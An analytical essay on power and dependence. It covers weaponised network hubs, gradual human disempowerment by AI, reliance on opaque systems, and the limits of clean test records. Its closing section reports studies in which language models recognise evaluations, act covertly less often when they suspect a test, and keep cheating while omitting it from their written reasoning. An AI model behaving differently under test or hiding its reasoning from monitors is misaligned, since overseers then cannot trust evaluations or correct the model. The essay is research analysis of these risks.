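Farrell and Newman think that global networks usually become more centralised as they grow, although writers on globalisation had often expected them to spread power out because a message can take many routes. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A service also becomes more useful to each member as others join, and the best-connected members learn the most, which attracts still more connections. Eventually a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A user who then leaves for a better service will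 find nobody there unless many others move at the same time. Roughly 300 cables now carry 97 percent of intercontinental internet traffic, even though the internet's designers meant it to have no centre.

A state with legal authority over a hub can use it as a weapon in two ways, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. The state can read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison where a few guards could watch everyone. It can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

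The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) is their main example of both. Banks founded this Belgian cooperative in the 1970s to replace telegrams and telex. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries. When an international anti-money-laundering body asked for its records in 1992, SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury decided that it could compel SWIFT to hand over data. SWIFT found this hard to resist, partly because it kept a full copy of its records in Virginia. For years it secretly gave the Treasury information about payments.

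Governments used the chokepoint against Iran. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other institutions were using SWIFT in 2010. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government punish SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union, under American pressure and worried itself about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving them. SWIFT then disconnected the banks, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". Getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 deal lifted it.

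The case shows that the ban hurt Iran enough to be worth bargaining over. It is harder to say how much the ban influenced Iran, because an embargo on Iranian oil came in the same year. But Farrell and Newman argue persuasively that two governments would have achieved less by closing only their own markets, since Iranian banks could have turned to partners elsewhere.

SWIFT gained almost nothing from being indispensable. Its members depended on it heavily, but the power from their dependence went to the governments that could give it orders. The operator of a system may therefore not be the one who holds power over its users. A government with authority over a hub also needs the legal means to use it. Farrell and Newman use this to explain why the United States read so much of the world's internet traffic but did not cut other countries off from its internet companies. It had strong surveillance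 laws, but it had largely committed itself to leaving online commerce alone. Some markets, such as international oil, have so many buyers and sellers that no hub controls the trade.

The usual reply is that using a hub as a weapon makes it less effective as one, because each use gives others a reason to build ways around it. Farrell and Newman partly agree. After the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, China's government set out to make more of its own chips. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and SWIFT dropped Iranian banks again, this time against the wishes of the European Union, Germany's foreign minister called for European payment channels. Both reactions are what we would expect from Hirschman's point about attention.

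The European attempt, however, shows that an alternative can exist and still do little to reduce anyone's dependence. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a payment channel for trade with Iran. It completed one transaction, and its shareholders closed it in 2023. Companies that wanted to keep doing business in America had good reason not to use it, whatever their governments said.

China responded differently and more effectively in 2025. It refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which car makers and arms manufacturers need. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence*, China answered American tariffs by shutting out American goods and announcing export controls that threatened to halt the US car industry, and the Trump administration rolled back its tariffs. The European Union, facing similar demands, had accepted high tariffs.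 In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that China had "cornered the market". China had a hub of its own rather than a way around America's, so a threat from either side could now hurt both. In their Foreign Affairs article *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman describe the United States as learning how it feels to be on the receiving end.

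### What systems need from people

An ordinary airline passenger can withhold her fare, but the airline hardly needs hers in particular. Most of the leverage people have over large systems is collective in this way. An airline can't fly without crews or pay them without passengers. A hospital needs nurses, a power company needs customers who pay their bills, and the government that regulates both needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In a democracy, politicians also need votes. People can therefore strike, take their money elsewhere or vote against whoever is in charge.

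This leverage is weaker when the people who use it are easier to replace. In August 1981 nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. Aviation still depended on their work, but the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept many flights going with supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike. Rebuilding the workforce took years, but the government could tolerate that. If software had been able to do the job, the strike would have caused the government very little difficulty.

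Nobody can replace a voter, but politicians need votes only as long as the rules say that the winner of an election takes office. If a president ignored an election result, the voters would have to rely on judges to rule against him, officers to refuse his orders and perhaps workers to stop the trains. The power of a vote therefore depends partly on other people's cooperation. Constitutions have a force of their own, and most politicians obey them without thinking about strikes, but it still matters what would happen if one of them didn't.

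### Gradual disempowerment

Kaczynski described how people could drift into ceding power as they grew more dependent on machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states may also come to need people less.

In their view people steer these systems in two ways. They do it openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems could not run without them. A government may build schools because it cares about children, but it also needs people who can read, work and pay tax. As AI takes over labour and thinking, this second reason fades. The open kind of steering then weakens too, because people who have lost their wages can buy less, and people whose work nobody needs can't usefully strike. No AI system has to want power or break a law for this to happen. Companies and ministries need only keep choosing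 whatever works better and costs less, and any that refuse may lose out to competitors. (An AI system that seizes power deliberately is a separate danger.)

To illustrate the economic part of the argument, again with invented numbers, suppose an economy pays out 100 units a year, 60 as wages and 40 to the owners of capital. Wage earners then direct much of what it produces, since farmers and builders make what wage earners will pay for. Now suppose AI does nearly all the work, the economy grows to 300 units and wages fall to 5. The share of spending controlled by people who live on wages falls from 60 percent to less than 2 percent. A government could make up the lost income with payments, and these people might live better than before. But they would depend on whoever decided the payments and have much less to offer in return. People would also lose influence inside companies, as machines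 took over the decisions that managers now make.

Of the three, culture's dependence on people is the hardest to picture. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, and a custom that ruined the people who held it would tend to die out with them or lose ground to the customs of healthier neighbours. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which reviews the paper, calls it a great point that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and so alive, and that this limit would disappear once human labour was obsolete. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and kept many of them company, an idea could also spread because it held attention, whatever its effect on readers. This is plausible but rests on less evidence than the economic argument. Harmful ideas already spread among people, and people without jobs would presumably still dislike some of what they read.

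States need people for money, force and administration. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd runs the risk that they will refuse, a risk he wouldn't face with machines. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off oil or other resources rather than taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI models process, repeats the comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This isn't credible for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens, who lack political power far more than they lack income.

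Without the exaggeration, the example suggests that a state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still keep them comfortable, perhaps to keep them quiet, while giving them little say. Norway also earns vast sums from oil, but it was a thorough democracy before anybody found the oil and has remained one. Rich democracies that adopt AI would start from a position more like Norway's. This is only partly reassuring, because Norway has always needed its people to teach, nurse, build and pay tax, and the argument concerns a state that would no longer need its people for these things.

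Losses in the three domains could reinforce one another by weakening people's ability to use one system to correct another. Today, if employers pay too little, workers can vote for a minimum wage, and if a government lies, newspapers can expose it. Suppose AI companies earn most of a country's income. They can pay for more lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to listen. People who get their news and friendship from those companies' products may come to think it natural that machines decide, and so object less when the government hands over another task. The laws that follow make it easier to replace the remaining workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises scenarios of this kind, describes the political outcome as an effective state that AI governs without democratic participation.

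By the working definition people would then have ceded power, even if nobody had gained power over them.

### Owners, voters and advisers

Ownership and law may protect people whose labour nobody needs. A retired teacher, for example, does no paid work, but the courts protect her savings and politicians compete for her vote. If everyone owned shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund, perhaps everyone could live as she does.

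The teacher's security, however, depends on the work of judges, police officers and tax collectors, most of whom expect to be old one day. The law might protect her just as well if machines did those jobs, but we can't tell from her case. Formal rights can also outlast the power behind them. British officials still do many things in the name of a king who decides almost none of them. England's landowners mostly kept their estates through the Industrial Revolution and were still rich long afterwards, but they lost their leading place in the country because so much of the new wealth came from factories other people owned. Law and ownership preserved much of the landowners' power-to, but their power over everyone else shrank.

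So ownership could well preserve comfort, and with it some influence. It would do the least for people who owned nothing when their wages fell, so the timing of any scheme to share ownership matters. *Position* likewise argues that governments should pass its token tax while they still have a reason to care what citizens need.

In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett suggested that peaceful, gradual human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He too mentioned the aristocracy, whose decline few people regret. The comparison works only if the change benefits someone whose interests count, as the aristocrats' loss of privilege benefited ordinary people. It would therefore fail if humans lost power to processes that benefited nobody. Barnett is questioning the value of human power, and he accepts for the sake of argument that people could lose it.

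A more hopeful criticism is that AI itself could help people keep their influence. If everybody had an honest AI adviser that was on their side, it could warn them that a law would cost them their influence, or that an institution had started to serve itself. Not everyone would have to listen. If a few companies behaved badly, the people whose advisers noticed could go to court or change the rules. On this view, gradual disempowerment would happen only if AI gave bad advice or people ignored good advice, so the idea adds less to the familiar worry about misaligned AI than it seems to.

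*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that companies and states would have AI advisers too. A company can design its systems to share information and work as a team, while a million people's advisers serve people with different wishes and have to reach agreement before they can act together. This is Emerson's point about coalitions applied to AI, and it is probably partly right, though good advisers might also make agreement much easier than it is now. Rich people could use their advisers to pursue strategies that poorer people couldn't afford. An adviser that strictly obeys the law might also refuse to help when the government is the problem and fixing it requires very disruptive reform.

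An adviser can tell the village that the cannery will soon install machines that make the village's fish unnecessary. While the cannery still needs the fish, the village can use that news to bargain for a share in the new business. If the news came a year later, the village would have nothing to bargain with. Good advisers would therefore be a strong defence against a loss that people hadn't noticed, but a weak one once the loss had already happened.

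Other critics say this is nothing new, because companies ignored laws and money bought influence long before AI. But those companies still needed enough people willing to run them, and any of those people could resign or talk to a journalist. The argument is about losing this limit, so bad behaviour by organisations still subject to it doesn't count against the argument. That behaviour could just as easily suggest that they would behave worse without the limit.

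The argument's weakest point is its evidence. A commenter on LessWrong complained that *Gradual Disempowerment* needed more concrete scenarios and more support for its empirical claims, and the mixed record of rentier states supports this criticism. *Why do we need social singularity?* adds that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If AI stopped improving once it could do half of all jobs, people who could do the other half would still have a lot of leverage, and employers would have to win them over.

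### What AI systems still need from people

AI systems currently can't keep themselves running. Nvidia, an American company, designs more than 85 percent of the specialised chips they run on, and other companies manufacture these chips using machines, chemicals and skills from several continents. Data centres need electricity from grids that people operate, and technicians to replace failed processors and cooling equipment. AI companies also need people to produce data by writing, grading models' answers and demonstrating how to do jobs, although models now generate some of the data used to train other models.

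If everyone who keeps AI systems running stopped work, the systems would stop too, some within hours and the rest as parts wore out. This gives humanity as a whole enormous leverage over AI, but most individuals have hardly any. A country where AI did the office work might still need 50,000 electricians and chip engineers. They could strike effectively, but their bargaining power would not automatically help a laid-off bookkeeper. The supply of chips also runs through a few hubs of the kind Farrell and Newman describe, and governments, including the United States, already restrict exports at some of them. A handful of companies and governments therefore hold most of the leverage over AI systems today, and the public has leverage only as far as it can influence them.

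Physical work would keep people necessary for longest. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast that could change once AI can do all the thinking. They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output could grow tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and a set of fully automatic factories could build a copy of itself about once a year. The third depends on microscopic machines that could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. These estimates are rough, since nobody has run an economy like that, and they don't include a starting date. Mines, building permits and power lines could also slow growth in the second stage. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), does include dates, and in it robots take over much of industry within about three years of the first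 superhuman AI researchers. But it is a detailed story about one possible future, which is weaker evidence for a date than a measured trend would be.

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people would still be necessary, perhaps more than ever, because the machines would lack hands. An electrician could refuse to connect a new factory, and so could all her colleagues. But she would be working to a plan she had not helped make and might not understand, and she would have to judge which factory to refuse while work under that plan was already producing the robots that would replace her.

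## Opacity and trust: relying on what one cannot understand

People rely every day on things they don't understand, and mostly come to no harm. A man who takes a blood pressure tablet each morning without knowing what it does to his arteries would be foolish to stop until he found out. His ignorance is fairly safe because other people can check the tablet for him. An electrician who doesn't understand a plan will find it hard to judge which part of it to refuse, and perhaps nobody else could check it either.

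### Who understands what

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them but not for all, because "intellect is too small and life too short". He thinks such beliefs can still be rational. If his doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, and he has good reasons to believe that she does, then he has good reasons to accept it. His reasons are about the doctor, such as that she has done the tests and knows how to read them, and they add nothing to the medical evidence. If he asks a second doctor about the first, he has to rely on the second doctor too.

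Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layman who overrules a cardiologist after an evening's reading will usually be wrong. But he can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert stands to gain from the answer, is lying or is covering for a colleague. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more to laymen than to other experts, who can test the argument itself and will catch a colleague who argues in bad faith. These checks protect a patient who doesn't understand his medicine. Thousands of pharmacologists could catch a mistake or a lie about it, so none of them gains much power over him from what he doesn't know.

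Sometimes a group has knowledge that no single member has. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors about a short-lived kind of particle. Around 50 physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data. Five teams then searched more than two million photographs for the events they wanted and found 47. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was calculated. Hardwig thinks that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the group knows something none of its members knows. Knowledge of a modern airliner is spread across many people in much the same way. For questions about power, which description is right matters less than whether someone can answer questions about each part and someone else can check the answers.

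Groups can also lose such knowledge. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) points out that banks still move trillions of dollars with programs written in COBOL, a 1960s language that most universities no longer teach. When the last people who understand one of these programs retire, it becomes opaque to everyone, even though its code hasn't changed.

Other processes are too long for any group to follow. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know every part of it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she never could. His main example is computer simulations, because they take too many steps for anyone to examine and justify each one. Dividing up the work, as the physicists did, wouldn't help,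 because there would still be far more steps than people could check.

Much harmless computing is opaque under this demanding definition. A bank's computers do more sums in an hour than its accountants could check in their lives, but the accountants needn't worry much, because they know the rule for each step and can check any sum they like. In machine learning, nobody writes the rule. Programmers set up a system with many adjustable values, often billions, and a procedure that gradually changes them until the outputs fit a set of examples. The programmers understand the procedure, but they may be unable to make sense of the resulting values.

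In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people might not understand a machine-learning algorithm: a company or government may keep it secret, most people can't read code, and the way a large learned model works doesn't match the way people reason. A court can order a company to publish its code, and schools can teach more people to read it, but neither would do much about the mismatch. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some of the opacity in machine learning does not come from its users' limitations.

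People relied on processes nobody understood long before computers existed. According to a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), people long used the word "sympathy" to name causes whose start and end they could see but whose workings they could not. Much of what happens in a person's own brain is just as hidden from her.

### Medicines that nobody can explain

The best precedent for relying on such things deliberately is medicine. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, includes the statement that its mechanism is unknown. Doctors have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for more than half a century and still aren't sure why it works. Chemists made aspirin in 1897, and patients took it for most of a century before anyone could explain it. (Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995, though the pharmacologist John Vane had worked out the main part by 1971.)

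The philosopher Alex John London argued from such cases in 2019 that doctors should be willing to use AI systems nobody can explain. He compares medicine with structural engineering. An engineer knows enough about loads and materials that her explanation of why a bridge will stand is good evidence that it will. Medical theories are far less reliable. Surgeons long removed much more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a mistaken theory about how to keep the disease from returning, and only trials showed that they were wrong. Many researchers expected beta-carotene to help prevent cancer, but high doses increased both cancer cases and deaths among people at high risk of lung cancer. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though each presumably had a plausible theory behind it.

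London infers that a careful trial is better evidence for a treatment than an explanation of it, and he thinks this applies to diagnostic software too. If an inexplicable system finds more cancers than one that doctors understand, choosing the one they understand will lead to more deaths. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", a phrase that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) use against his own position in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. But London thinks regulators should allow a system only for tasks on which trials have shown it to be accurate, and that hospitals should keep auditing it.

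A well-known failure shows why those conditions matter. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die, which was true in the data because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to choose whom to send home might have killed some patients with asthma. *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms* treats mistakes like this as a warning against naively accepting a black box's output. London correctly replies that the network accurately predicted deaths under existing care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needed care. Still, the researchers discovered the problem because they had also trained a simpler model on the same data and could read its rules.

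Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and doctors may ignore a system they can't understand. Suppose, to invent some figures, that doctors alone get 80 percent of cases right, a black box gets 95 percent and an interpretable system 92 percent. Doctors follow the black box in 60 percent of cases and the interpretable system in 90 percent, and otherwise go by their own judgment. If the cases where they ignore the system are no harder than the rest, their results are

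$$0.6 \times 95 + 0.4 \times 80 = 89 \text{ percent}$$

with the black box, and

$$0.9 \times 92 + 0.1 \times 80 = 90.8 \text{ percent}$$

with the less accurate system. This is a good reason not to rank systems by accuracy alone. But London could accept it, because a trial can measure how patients fare when doctors actually use each system. It gives doctors no reason to demand an explanation where a trial has shown that patients do better without one.

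Another response to opacity is to explain a system's output after it has been produced. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) gives the example of highlighting the text that was important to the output. Hatherley and colleagues point out that such explanations only approximate what the original system did. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis also learns little from seeing which patch of the scan influenced it most.

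In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch think that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy and knowledge, doctors would have a professional obligation to bring their verdicts into line with the system's, even if they couldn't follow its reasoning. A doctor would then sign the diagnosis without really deciding it. The hospital would still decide whether to use the system, and it could judge by whether patients recovered.

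London's argument depends heavily on people being able to judge results without the system's help. They can recognise health, so they can tell whether a treatment has worked. But suppose a system advised a government on a treaty whose effects would take thirty years to appear, and historians would then disagree about whether those effects were good. Nobody could run a trial of that advice, and the government might have only an explanation to rely on.

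Zittrain calls the gap between what people can use and what they can explain "intellectual debt". He thinks such debt can be well worth having, and that only a consummate pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he expects machine learning to let people build up far more of it, and he sees three dangers in that.

The most immediate problem with relying on an opaque system is that people who don't know why it works can't predict when it will stop working. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image-recognition system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a model turtle so that the system classified it as a rifle from every angle. The system's millions of correct answers about ordinary photographs had not revealed this weakness.

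Systems can also affect one another in ways that nobody has examined. In 2011 two Amazon sellers were apparently using simple pricing rules for a used book about the genetics of flies. One set its price at 99.83 percent of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059 percent of the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.27059 \approx 1.268$$

and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. A child could have understood either rule, but nobody had considered them together. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten drugs make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

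Zittrain worries most that fewer researchers will look for the theory behind answers that work. Companies may be content with the answers alone and keep them private, and universities may choose research for its funding. He proposes a public "balance sheet" that would record where institutions rely on answers they can't explain. Companies would deposit important data sets and algorithms where academics could study them. People would then at least know which unexplained systems could do the most harm if they failed.

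### What a clean record proves

Trials can take the place of an explanation only if there are enough of them. Suppose a surgeon has done $n$ operations and has never cut a patient's bile duct by mistake. If the true chance of doing so is $p$ each time, and the operations are independent, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To see how large $p$ could be without making the record very surprising, we can set this equal to 5 percent:

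$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a surgeon has performed $n$ operations without a complication, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk is about $3/n$. If the risk were any higher, the chance of seeing no complications would be less than one in 20. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming to have no deaths or no complications. It works well for more than about 30 operations. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon's true complication rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

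The same goes for drugs. If 3,000 people take a new drug in a trial and none of them die from it, its death rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, it would kill 10,000 people if ten million took it. This is one reason regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approving a drug.

But the rule gives only an upper limit, and people who know more than the record shows can often make a better estimate. By the rule, a new jet engine that has run for 3,000 hours without failing could fail as often as once every 1,000 hours. Nobody who knew that similar engines fail about once in a million hours would believe this. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information and warns that using the upper limit as a precaution can backfire in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains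 that excess caution also accumulates when people combine several limits. If each of ten parts has an upper limit of 0.1 percent, the limits add up to 1 percent, but it is very unlikely that every part is as bad as its record allows.

People who understand how an engine works can be justifiably confident in it after modest testing, but those who rely on an opaque system have little besides its record to go on, so they may need an enormous amount of testing to be equally confident.

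Just how much testing becomes clear from aviation. Regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. To show this from a clean record alone, engineers would need

$$\frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \times 10^{9} \text{ hours}$$

which is about 342,000 years on one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still take 342 years, and airlines would have scrapped the design long before then.

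Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, did a related calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for software that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Someone running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and running 10,000 copies would shorten the wait to 114 years. They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from bugs already fixed. In six experimental programs, the failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs, but even if that trend continued to the target, just finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

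London's argument works for medicine partly because medicine rarely needs to be as reliable as aviation. A cancer patient might gladly take a drug that killed one patient in 10,000, but if one flight in 10,000 crashed, the world would lose roughly ten aircraft a day.

### How aviation manages without such a record

Since engineers can't test a whole aircraft for long enough, they rely on knowing how it works. They go through its parts, ask how each could fail and what would happen next, and try to make sure that no single failure can bring the aircraft down. If a vital pump fails once in 100,000 hours, for example, they install two. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both will fail in the same hour is

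$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. The engineers need about 300,000 hours of clean tests to support the figure for one pump, and 20 pumps on a bench can supply these in under two years. Their understanding of the design thus turns a test that would take hundreds of thousands of years into one they can finish before the aircraft is ready.

The benefit of a backup depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose two pumps each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects both pumps, such as dirty fuel, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli especially doubt that separately written programs fail independently. Two teams can misread the same instruction or mishandle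 the same difficult case, and experiments with such programs support this doubt. Engineers also cannot confirm independence by testing at the failure rates they need, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

Engineers have to make an aircraft checkable while they are designing it. Johnson and Butler of NASA argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can calculate a system's reliability accurately only if few of its parts interact and the interactions are simple enough to model. A company with a cleverer but more complicated design may have to simplify it so that engineers can check it.

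The manufacturer also has to persuade a regulator, who can refuse to certify the aircraft. For software, regulators mostly examine how the company specified, wrote and tested the program, because nobody can prove that it fails as rarely as they would like. Certification can go wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. When an aircraft crashes, investigators who don't work for the manufacturer or the airline recover the flight recorders, examine the wreckage and publish what they find. Airlines and manufacturers can then correct the fault in every aircraft of that type, which makes passengers in other countries safer too.

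All of this requires people who can explain why something failed. If a company had kept the right records, investigators of an AI failure could rerun the same system on the same inputs as often as they liked, which nobody can do with a crashed aircraft. But unless they could also understand what happened inside the system, they might not know which other inputs would cause the same failure, or whether a correction had removed the cause.

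### Trust and reliance

A passenger doesn't read accident reports before she boards. We would normally say she trusts the airline, but philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance.

Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust is reliance on another's goodwill, and that someone who trusts can be betrayed as well as disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept late one day, they would have had the wrong time, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never offered to keep time for them. On this view, a passenger can trust a ship's captain but can only rely on its gearbox, because a gearbox has no goodwill.

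C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that to trust something is to stop questioning it, and that people can trust objects in this way. A climber hanging from a rope doesn't keep asking herself whether it will hold, and she could hardly climb if she did. Because people's minds are limited, they have to trust a great many things like this. They may then fail to notice when something they trust goes wrong or someone changes it.

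Baier's and Nguyen's accounts fit different ways of losing power. Baier's fits dependence that another agent can exploit, because only someone with a choice can betray trust. Nguyen's fits the drift that Kaczynski described, in which people can lose power without anyone betraying them. Officials who stop questioning a system because its decisions have been good may also stop practising the skills they would need to question it.

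In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the sociologist Anthony Giddens discussed trust in "expert systems", his term for organised bodies of technical knowledge such as aviation and medicine. Most people encounter these systems only through a few representatives, such as a family doctor or a cabin crew. A flight attendant who stays cheerful during turbulence reassures passengers, although her manner is no evidence that the wings are sound. Giddens also noted that this kind of trust is often little more than accepting a situation that offers few alternatives, so someone who flies only because there is no ferry may look the same as someone who trusts the airline.

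The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued that no one should trust AI, and the philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on an AI system but can trust only the people and organisations behind it. On this view, a machine has no goodwill and can't answer for what it does, and its makers may escape blame if the public thinks of it as the one to be trusted or distrusted. This is good advice about a gearbox or a ticket machine, but it is less helpful if the makers don't know what their system will do. Even honest makers could be wrong about it, so their good character would be no reason to rely on the machine.

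When a machine's makers understand it, strangers can reasonably trust the people behind it if someone would probably have caught those people being careless or dishonest. Independent inspectors are the most obvious safeguard, if they can see what they need to and don't lose their jobs for finding fault. They protect passengers much as other experts protect laymen in Hardwig's account.

Legal liability gives a company a reason to be careful even about faults that inspectors miss, but that reason is weaker where nobody knows whom to sue. *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms* discusses whether clinicians or data scientists should answer for a computer's misdiagnosis, and reports that policy-makers facing similar questions elsewhere reached no clear consensus. Companies and regulators also need to publish failures. If a company announces 10,000 successes and keeps quiet about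 its failures, its record only looks clean, and a customer who applied the rule of $3/n$ to its figures would be badly misled.

Given all this, a passenger can sensibly stop asking questions, because other people go on asking them for her.

### When a system can recognise a test

Inspectors usually take it for granted that a thing doesn't behave differently because they are inspecting it. With a drug they are right, since a molecule of aspirin does the same thing in a trial as in a kitchen. (Patients do behave differently in trials, which is why researchers give some of them a dummy pill.)

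Volkswagen's diesel cars showed that a machine can pass a test and behave differently in use. By 2015 the company had sold about 11 million cars with software that detected the official emissions test, partly from the way the steering wheel moved, and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed the difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by fitting cars with instruments and driving them on the road.

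It is easy to work out how much this weakens a record. Suppose a system recognises a fraction $q$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining $n(1-q)$ tests tell us anything about how it behaves at other times, so the upper limit on its failure rate becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on a system's failure rate is 0.1 percent if the system recognises none of them as tests and 10 percent if it recognises 99 percent of them. If it recognises all of them, testing can't set any limit. Testers who don't know what share of the tests the system recognises can't tell which limit applies.

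Language models, the AI systems that produce text, can often recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for human readers and 50 percent for guessing. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the study doesn't show whether they would consider the question unprompted, or behave differently if they recognised a test.

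In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But after training, the model's reasoning also included more frequent statements that it might be in a test. The researchers found that such awareness made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have depended on this awareness, and it is hard to say how much.

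Anthropic reported something similar about its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. In one set of automated tests, the model remarked in about 13 percent of the transcripts that it seemed to be in a test. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that went with such remarks, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which had made it harder to test them reliably before release.

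A model may be more cautious when it appears to be under test simply because its training rewarded caution in such situations, without it plotting anything. But the cause affects how the model might misbehave later. If caution in test-like situations is only a habit, the model will probably misbehave in fairly random ways outside them. A model that behaved well in tests in order to pass them would be concealing something, as Volkswagen's engineers were, and might misbehave only when it had something to gain.

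Knowing what a model was thinking would help testers, and for a while it seemed possible. Many models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer, so people can read this reasoning for signs that a model has recognised a test or plans to cheat. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from several rival companies, called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity and urged developers to preserve it.

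A model's written reasoning can leave out what actually determined its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Researchers at OpenAI found that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating could keep cheating but stop writing about it.

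Some models' reasoning has also become harder to read. OpenAI's o3 scattered words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" through its reasoning in ways that made little sense to readers. Arun Jose (2025) compared 14 reasoning models and found that training them to get right answers often made their reasoning illegible, although their final answers remained clear. Anthropic's models were an exception. The models seemed to use the illegible passages to reach their answers, because accuracy fell by 53 percent when they could use only the legible parts.

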